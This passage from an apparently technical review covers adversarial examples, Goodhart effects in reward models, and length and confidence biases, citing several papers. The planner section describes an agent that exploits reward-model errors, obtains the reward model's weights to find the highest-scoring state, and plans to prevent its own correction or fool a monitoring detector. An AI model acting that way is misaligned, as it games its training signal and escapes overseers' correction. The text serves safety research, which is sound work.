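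"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. The researchers then searched for errors by gradient ascent from random points, staying on the same sphere so that the correct label couldn't change. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair was 1.25 apart.

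On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate of a random point is about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, in size. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction one calls north. Gilmer and colleagues prove that a set of errors of a given size is farthest from other points, on average, when it forms a round cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface begins about 0.10 above the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from it.

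This limit holds for every model, whatever its design or training. Reducing the error rate raises the limit only slowly. At one error in ten million, the largest possible average distance is about 0.23, little more than twice what it is with 100,000 times as many errors. The networks trained in the experiments came close to these limits.

Another of their networks performed well on average but still failed in the worst case. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid described by 500 numbers, and it could classify every point correctly only if all of them lay between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors in 20 million tests, and the researchers estimated its error rate at $10^{-20}$. Yet 325 of the 500 numbers were outside the range. Their effects cancelled out on a typical point, but a search could find points where they didn't. When the researchers started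 the same network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, the average loss fell but the worst case got worse, and within 1,000 steps they could find errors again.

This network reached a perfect solution when it trained on 50 million fresh points, so errors are avoidable even in high dimensions. The theorem applies only to models that make some errors.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied similar geometry to photographs. Take a photograph that a classifier gets right and make many copies, adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Let $\mu$ be the share of copies that the classifier gets wrong. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for $\mu$ below one half,

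$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error}\ \le\ -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $\mu$. If the classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33 standard deviations of an error. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, each noisy copy lies about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, standard deviations from the original. With $\sigma=0.1$, the noise moves the image by about 5.5, and a further change of 0.23 or less is enough to reach an error from at least half of the copies.

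The best arrangement of errors is again the simplest one, a flat boundary with all the errors on the far side. Of the thousands of directions in the noise, only the one perpendicular to the boundary then matters, and the noise in that direction is a single normal variable. If 1% of copies cross the boundary, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the center.

The theorem concerns noisy copies, but adversarial examples usually start from a clean photograph, for which the distance of $2.33\sigma$ is exact only if the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues measured how far real networks depart from the flat-boundary prediction, and most test images came close to it. In one ImageNet example, the classifier mistook 0.1% of noisy copies for a miniature poodle. The noise moved those copies by about 31. A flat boundary would put the nearest error 0.246 from the clean photograph, and an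 attack found one at 0.189. Adversarially trained networks had errors somewhat further away than predicted. One trained on handwritten digits did not fit the pattern, because it became more robust to small changes without doing better in noise.

Eliminating errors on noisy images is difficult. Ford and colleagues trained a network on images with noise of size 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. As long as such errors remain, most noisy copies of an image must have a misclassified image nearby. The argument doesn't transfer directly to text, which can't be changed by small numerical amounts, or to image distributions with unknown geometry.

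### When the true objective keeps rising

A missing guarantee is compatible with a good outcome. Suppose the proxy score $U$ is the true quality $V$ plus an independent error $X$, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Gao and colleagues give the average true quality at a given proxy score:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

If quality and error have equal variance, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in quality, and if error has nine times the variance of quality, the share falls to a tenth. Much of the gain in proxy score is then error, but quality itself never falls.

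The worst-case bounds can be extremely loose. If $V$ and $X$ both have variance 1 and we select the answer with the highest proxy score out of 1,000, that score averages 4.6, of which 2.3 points are real quality and 2.3 are error. The mean absolute error before selection was 0.8, so the bound on the error from the largest density ratio is about 800. The bound from mean squared error is 32.

The outcome changes if very large errors are more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

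If true quality and error are both normally distributed with variance 1, the most likely way for an answer to reach a score of 10 is with 5 points of each. If errors instead exceed any size $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^3$, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 answers, while quality above 10 still has a probability of less than $10^{-23}$. Nearly all answers that score above 10 are then ordinary answers with a huge error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if independent errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of answers above a threshold returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

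A KL penalty doesn't remove the danger from heavy tails. In the same example, a policy could behave as before 99.9% of the time and otherwise give answers with errors above 10,000. This would add more than 10 points to its average proxy score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats from the original policy. Policies that use answers from further out in the tail can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with almost no change in true quality. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. They can't exist if the proxy's score is bounded.

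Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary answers were roughly normally distributed, and the scores of random text showed no clear sign of heavy tails either. They also searched for high-scoring text, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The result is only mildly reassuring, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and the models are small by current standards.

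Light-tailed errors aren't enough to make high scores reliable if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with variance 1. The proxy adds normal errors with variance 4 to answers with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. It is right on average at every level of quality. But very high scores come almost entirely from the middle group, because its errors vary more than quality does. Answers that score at least 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, while those that score at least 3 average about 0.34. Gao and colleagues measured a decline in the true objective under heavy optimization, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence caused it.

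### How much information a safe objective would need

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) go further and give conditions under which strong optimization of almost any proxy leads to bad outcomes. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy that scores outcomes. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

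Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents designed without any information about what the designer wants. The first has a policy chosen without any information. An example is a robot controlled by an untrained network, which would probably fall over and lie there. The second has superhuman abilities and maximizes an arbitrary objective, such as the output of an untrained network that takes camera images as input. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The researchers assume that the second result is far worse than the first, and they call an outcome catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold between the two.

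They then ask how much information about the designer's wishes the proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold. With the value of outcomes scaled to lie between −1 and 1, their main theorem gives a minimum:

$$\text{bits}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, $v$ is slightly above the value that an agent achieves by maximizing an arbitrary objective, and $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin toss that comes up heads with probability $x$. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the highest of these chances.

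The KL term is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer must specify the proxy before knowing which outcomes will be possible. If outcomes fall at random into a billion groups and only one group turns out to be reachable, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in every group. With a threshold of 0.5, $v=0.001$ and $p=10^{-9}$, the minimum is about four billion bits. One comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, and Stiennon and colleagues used fewer than 65,000 comparisons in their summarization work.

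These numbers are only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't supply realistic ones. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about any other. This assumption rules out generalization, which is the reason people use learned proxies.

Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, while different groups are still independent. They argue that the minimum can stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same circumstances. That is plausible for narrow groups. But if a group is as broad as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt", a capable agent might nearly always be able to reach it, so $p$ would be close to 1 and the factor $1/p$ would make little difference. How much the theorem implies for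 real systems depends largely on how broadly a reward model can generalize.

Limited optimization can still be useful in this model. Marklund and colleagues prove that if uninformed policies differ in how well they turn out, then with any amount of information, however small, some proxy, optimized to some degree, gives a better expected result than an uninformed policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't identify the right amount of optimization.

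*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a similar model with a milder result. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a random fraction $p$ of the answers is relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a policy that may move by at most $K$ nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

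If every answer is relevant and there are 300,000 comparisons, the data can support about 13 nats of useful optimization and a gain of 5.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise the maximum gain only to 5.6. Optimization beyond what the data supports is wasted, but it isn't catastrophic in this model, because an answer picked without any knowledge of the rewards is, on average, as good as one from the starting policy. Marklund and colleagues instead assume that pursuing an arbitrary objective is far worse than doing nothing. The two models differ mainly in what they assume a capable agent does to the world when its objective is wrong.

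### A planner that searches for errors

Some alignment researchers worry most about agents that plan. Suppose designers can judge outcomes perfectly, for example through long deliberation by careful people, but doing this for every training example is impractical. They train a reward model to imitate these judgments, then train an agent to get high scores from it. If the agent has no other goals, any failure must come from errors in the reward model.

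A common remedy is to have people judge the agent's new behavior and retrain the reward model on their judgments. This works if the agent finds the reward model's errors by trial and error, because people can see the bad behavior and correct the score. But an agent that can predict the results of its actions might find an error while planning. People would then see no evidence of the error until the agent carried out the plan, which may be too late if the harm is immediate and permanent. The agent might even plan to prevent the correction, since retraining would lower the planned outcome's score.

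In an extreme case, the agent could obtain the reward model's weights, use gradient ascent to find the situation with the highest possible score, and work out how to bring it about. This is like feature visualization, except that the agent optimizes its actions instead of an image's pixels. The reward model's highest-scoring state of the world might be as strange as the pictures that feature visualization produces.

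*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, generalizes the argument. Most plans for making AI systems safe use helper models to train or check a main system, and a helper is at risk if the main system is able to exploit its errors and has an incentive to do so. The essay rates the risk as high when a reward model supplies the training signal, because the main system can then do well in training by exploiting the reward model's errors. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, where the main system has little to gain from the helper's errors, and for tools that only inspect a finished system.

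The essay cites KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, as evidence that greater general ability might not make helpers robust without special effort. An opponent trained with less than 14% as much computing power beat KataGo in 97% of games by exploiting its weaknesses. The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they will do so afterward and 35% that they never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. These are personal estimates from March 2023, before most of the progress of the last three years.

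The planner argument requires that the proxy score some harmful outcomes above every good one, and that the agent be able to reach them. The density-ratio bound can't rule out such outcomes, because a planner may choose actions that the starting policy would never take. But the bound is not evidence that they exist for a particular reward model, and a very good one might give its highest scores to outcomes only a little worse than the best. Some critics also reply that nobody needs to build an agent that searches so widely for high scores.

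Designers could add a detector that rejects plans leading to unfamiliar situations. Its task would be easier than the reward model's, since it would only have to classify situations as familiar or unfamiliar, not rate how good they are. But if the detector is also learned, the planner's search will favor harmful plans that lead to situations the detector misclassifies as familiar.

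## Second view: the model relies on real signals that people do not use

A model may fail under optimization because it learned a pattern that does predict the label in its training data, but that an optimizer can produce or reverse without changing anything people care about. This is a more specific cause than a missing guarantee. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explained adversarial examples this way in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

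Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier uses any pattern that improves it. People recognize a cat partly by its ears, but training gives ears no priority over a faint pattern of pixel values that predicts "cat" equally well. If the classifier relies on both, an attacker can reverse the faint pattern without changing the ears. The picture then contains real evidence for the wrong label, but people can't see that evidence. If this view is right, part of the problem lies in the data, and training a model to a better test score wouldn't remove it.

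### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labeled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each input:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho>0}_{\text{useful}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma>0}_{\text{robustly useful}}$$

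Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. A useful non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make the correlation negative.

Suppose pictures of 100 by 100 pixels come in two classes. Every pixel has an average brightness of 0.51 in one class and 0.49 in the other, with independent random noise of size 0.1. A single pixel identifies the class only 54% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 pixels shrinks the noise to 0.001, so the average brightness identifies the class almost perfectly, and its correlation with the label is 0.995. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.02 in the wrong direction changes that correlation to −0.995. A person would hardly notice the shift because it is much smaller than the noise. If the pictures also contained a large object that was bright in one class and dark in the other, the same shift would barely affect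 that feature.

For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, separates the two effects. If $f(x)=a^\top x/\|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$, then the correlation under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The second term is the furthest that a change of size $\varepsilon$ can move the feature. When the max norm limits the change, $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the brightness example the two terms are 0.995 and 1.99. Goh looked for features that were both useful and fragile in real photographs of trucks and frogs. None of the basic patterns he examined was both, but he produced such a feature by adding up many weak, fragile ones.

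Training can give a fragile feature more weight than a robust one. Ilyas and colleagues analyze a task with two normally distributed classes that have opposite means, where the best classifier weights each independent direction by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one direction has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their weights are then 1 and 40, and on a typical example they contribute 1 and 4 to the score. Lowering the second value by 0.2 changes its contribution from 4 to −4, which reverses the classification. Adversarial training on this task treats every direction as noisier than it is, which mainly reduces the weight of the second one.

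### Rebuilding images from a robust model's features

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should let ordinary training produce a robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories such as cats, frogs and trucks.

They first used adversarial training to obtain a robust network. For each training photograph, they then picked another at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to the original. They gave the new image the original's label. The random starting photograph is unrelated to that label, so only patterns that the robust network uses should predict it. They then trained a new network on these images by standard training and tested it on unaltered test photographs.

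| Training | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy, changes up to 0.25 | Robust accuracy, changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The sizes of the changes in the table are Euclidean norms. A change of size 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by just over one brightness step out of 255.

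Rebuilding the images raised robust accuracy against such changes from 4.5% to 48.2%, even though the fresh network never saw an attack in training. The control in the last row shows that the rebuilding procedure doesn't produce robustness by itself. Training on the rebuilt images achieves only part of the robustness that adversarial training does, partly because the fresh network's robustness didn't fully generalize. Its robust accuracy was 77% on the rebuilt images it had trained on but only 62% on rebuilt test images.

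### Training on images with the wrong labels

In the other experiment, only the fragile clues match the labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network. For each training photograph, they then chose a target category, changed the pixels slightly so that the network classified the photograph as the target, and replaced the correct label with the target. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

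In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other, each category had a fixed target; for example, every bird became a "cat" and every cat became a "deer". They then trained a new network on each altered set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with fixed targets, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a nine-category version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

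In the experiment with fixed targets, every training picture labeled "cat" showed a bird, and every picture of a cat was labeled "deer". Someone who learned from what the pictures show would call the cats in the test set deer and score close to zero. Yet the network classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly. Only the tiny changes to the pictures connected the label "cat" with anything catlike, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

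The visible clues also predicted the training labels, so the new network could have learned them instead, but it gave the answer they implied for only 16.2% of test photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also used a robust network to make the changes, which left few fragile patterns to learn from. A network trained on those images gave the answer implied by the visible clues 65.5% of the time and the correct answer 5.8% of the time.

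The preference for fragile patterns depends on the attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the fixed-target experiment with a smaller network. With changes limited in max norm, the network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the label implied by the visible features 40.4% of the time. With a Euclidean limit, it gave the correct label more often, 33.2% of the time compared with 27.3%.

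### Leakage and distillation

Goh, Nakkiran and other researchers published comments on these experiments in the online journal Distill in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) proposed that the altered images might contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a visible, robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the new labels are random, the feature is at first unrelated to them. But the attack pushes it slightly toward the new label in every image, perhaps by 0.1. This creates a weak correlation that a model can learn from.

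To measure this, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten linear features that he could prove were robust. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so leakage could explain a substantial part of the 63.3%. More complex robust features might explain more. With fixed targets, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh found no evidence of leakage.

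In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had designed the fixed-target version to address this problem. In that version, the visible feature starts out pointing to the wrong category, and a push of 0.1 is too small to reverse it. The 43.7% result is therefore the better evidence, although it is smaller.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that a network can learn from wrong labels even when nobody alters the images. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the 50,000 training photographs. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 photographs the first had mislabeled, keeping the wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace concluded that it had learned about the first network through those labels, which is called distillation. In a more extreme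 case, a network that recognized handwritten digits labeled pictures of clothing as digits. A new network trained on these pictures and labels recognized 91% of real digits.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that something like distillation happens, but say that the second network learns the features themselves from the first. If the first network had learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it might label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on that mistake could learn the same association, which would help on the test set because frogs often do appear against green. They also point out that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool the first network, but from which a new network learns almost nothing about the correct labels. Training on wrong labels that match the first network's predictions is therefore not always enough for a second network to learn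 to classify correctly.

Wallace's result means that good accuracy after training on wrong labels doesn't by itself show that the network used invisible patterns. His unaltered photographs may contain visible reasons for the mistakes, such as the grass. But in the fixed-target experiment, a simple rule determines every label from the true category. The labels contain no other information about the first network, so whatever the second network learned about real cats must have come from the small changes.

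The formal definition is weaker than the experiments. Goh showed that it also counts a mixture of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one as useful and non-robust, even though an attacker would reverse the mixture by changing only the useless part. Nakkiran considers the definition empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all ordinary data. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition needs to be more precise, but argue that the fixed-target experiment rules out Goh's mixture as the main explanation. If the attack had changed only useless components, the new network would have learned to link the useful ones with the wrong labels and failed the test.

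### Are these features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a pattern can help a model predict labels without helping it learn much about images. They trained models without labels on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features, as in the last row of the table. Some models learned to match altered versions of the same image, others to fill in hidden patches, and others to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's internal representation and compared its accuracy with the accuracy achieved when the same kind of model was trained on the original photographs.

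On CIFAR-10, images with non-robust features retained as little as 31% of the normal accuracy, depending on the learning method, while images rebuilt from a robust network retained at least 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular way of learning. The non-robust features they extracted from networks trained without labels didn't carry over to other methods either.

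They also question the robustness of the rebuilt images. Under a stronger set of attacks, with changes up to 0.5, ordinary training on such images gave 18.9% robust accuracy, not far below the 21.9% in the table. Under an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps, training without labels on similar images gave almost no robust accuracy, only 0.2% for one method. Filtering the data doesn't seem to be enough for robustness across learning methods.

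These findings are evidence against calling non-robust features a basic part of what images contain, but they matter less for the risk to a learned proxy. A shortcut that is useful only for predicting people's choices can still raise a reward model's test accuracy, and an optimizer can still exploit it.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained a network on fixed-target images so that it would learn non-robust features, then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only robust ones. The network did better than guessing, which suggests that the non-robust features it learned are related to visible patterns.

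On the nine-category version of ImageNet, it scored between 22% and 25%, compared with 11% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, it scored only 11% to 14% on images rebuilt from robust networks, compared with 10% for guessing. So at least some fragile features belong to a larger, meaningful pattern, and a network can respond to them when the rest of the pattern is missing.

### Length as a non-robust feature

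A feature that people can see is still non-robust if an optimizer can change it separately from the quality it usually accompanies. Answer length is one such feature, because thorough answers tend to be long, but a language model can also write long answers that aren't thorough.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer of two answers was preferred in three datasets. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, which contains people's preferences between answers to open questions. The figure was 59.6% in Stack, which takes its preferences from votes on technical questions, and 63.1% in RLCD, which contains conversations with automatically generated preferences.

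Let $y$ be +1 if the first answer in a pair is preferred and −1 otherwise, and let $f$ be +1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The longer answer is preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, so the correlation between $y$ and $f$ is 0.557 − 0.443, or about 0.11, which makes length a useful feature. If an optimizer is allowed to pad the worse answer with filler until it is longer, the correlation becomes −1. Length is therefore a useful non-robust feature, in the sense Ilyas and colleagues defined, when padding is the allowed change.

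Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove the length cue. WebGPT's 19,600 comparisons already estimate the 55.7% figure to within about 0.7 percentage points, and a much larger sample would still give a figure near 55.7% rather than 50%. More data may help a model learn finer signs of quality, and if those signs captured everything labelers cared about, length would add nothing to its predictions. Until then, a model that uses length predicts people's choices better than one that ignores it, including on fresh test data from the same source.

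The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained relied heavily on length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. On most training pairs, the models gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When a model scored the answer labeled worse much higher than the other, that answer was nearly always the longer one.

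Reinforcement learning then made the answers longer. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). To see how much of the gain in reward came from something other than length, Singhal and colleagues compared answers within bands of 20 tokens. Improvements within these bands made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT figure was 15%.

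They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at how close an answer was to a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting policy 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. By this measure, reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did almost no better than a rule about length.

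But the judges may have favored long answers themselves, and the policies trained on length had learned to do more than write longer answers. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy away from repetition and toward more descriptive text. Longer answers can also be legitimately better when they contain more information.

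Changing the data helped in some cases. The researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this removed the correlation between length and score. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of the standard policy's 257, and the judges preferred them 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

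### Newer reward models and confident tone

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for long answers, and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench2 ranking at the time. They took school math problems and paired a wrong answer with a correct one that was either similar in length or padded to more than twice as long. An older model favored the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

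Confident tone, like length, is a cue that an optimizer can easily increase without improving the answer. Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers and left others direct. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the direct one, although the hedged one would have served a reader better. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

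Penalizing one of these cues may push the policy toward another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter language model against one of these newer reward models, with and without a penalty on length. Without the penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and factual accuracy changed little. With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the problem.

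Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, use scores on a fixed set of answers to tell a correction that works from one that shifts the bias elsewhere. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because the difference appears only in the answers the optimized policy later writes. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported the evidence needed to rule out such a shift.

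## Third view: robustness can be learned, at a price in data and accuracy

Other researchers think that a robust proxy is possible but would take a lot of resources to train. On this view, a model with adversarial examples has learned enough to do well on average but not in the worst case. More examples, larger networks and more computing power would narrow the gap, perhaps with some loss of ordinary accuracy. For a reward model, people would have to provide some of the additional data by making more judgments.

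### Why robust accuracy takes more examples

Schmidt and colleagues calculated how much extra data robustness requires in an artificial task. Two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common, and each input has $d$ coordinates. An example is the mean of its class, $\theta$ or $-\theta$, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector $w$, and classifies a new input by the sign of $w^\top x$.

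As with any linear classifier, an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The error rates are therefore

$$\text{ordinary: }\ \Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\theta}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{robust: }\ \Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\theta-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

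where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

Suppose the data has 10,000 coordinates, with class means of plus or minus 1 and noise of standard deviation 5 in each, and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.25. After a single training example, a new input's score averages about 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The score has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds 3.9 standard deviations, so the ordinary error is about 0.004%. But the weights are mostly noise. Their average size is about 4.1, although the true means have size 1, and the attacker gains from every weight whether or not it carries signal. The attack lowers the score by about 10,170, which is slightly more than the average score, so the robust error is 53%.

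Averaging more examples shrinks the noise in the weights. With two examples, the robust error falls to about 7%. With four, it falls to about 0.03%, because the attack removes only about 5,400 of the 10,000 points and the spread is about 1,350.

The same reasoning shows how the number of examples needed for robustness grows with dimension. With $n$ examples, the noise in each weight has size $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the attack reduces the signal of $d$ by roughly $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$. For the signal to survive, $n$ must exceed about $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. When $\sigma^2$ is a small enough constant multiple of $\sqrt d$, a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy takes on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples.

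### Why a better algorithm can't avoid the cost

Schmidt and colleagues proved that every method needs nearly as many examples as simple averaging. They draw each coordinate of $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution and ask what a learner could know about $\theta$ after seeing $n$ examples. The best estimate, $\bar z$, is the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, shrunk toward zero. As far as the learner can tell, new positive inputs come from a normal distribution centered on $\bar z$, and new negative inputs from one of the same shape centered on $-\bar z$.

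If no coordinate of $\bar z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both clouds are then centered on zero, and nothing in the training data helps to tell them apart. Any rule the learner has chosen, linear or not, is wrong half the time on average. The attacker doesn't even need to know the rule, only the training examples. In general,

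$$\text{expected robust error}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Pr\!\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\ \max_i|v_i|\le\varepsilon\right],$$

where $v$ is a list of $d$ independent standard normal values.

With 10,000 coordinates, this bound is too loose to rule out a better method than averaging, but it becomes informative at a larger scale. With 100 million coordinates, noise of size 50 and the same allowed change of 0.25, one example is still enough for an ordinary error of about 0.003%, but no method that sees only four examples can have an expected robust error below 48%.

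The bound depends on the kind of data. In a second task, which Schmidt and colleagues call the Bernoulli model, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with a fixed pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. With 10,000 coordinates and a 60% agreement rate, a linear classifier built from one example is again wrong less than 0.01% of the time, and a change of 0.05 per coordinate makes it wrong on most inputs. But the learner can round each coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying. Rounding removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

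A rounding step of this sort greatly reduced the number of examples that networks needed for robustness on the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits, but it made no significant difference on the color photographs of CIFAR-10. In 2018, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network that resisted attack on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of the test images. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87% (the paper's text misprints this as the error). The network could evidently represent a rule that was robust on the images it had seen, but that robustness didn't carry over to new ones. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images might be too few.

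### When accuracy and robustness conflict

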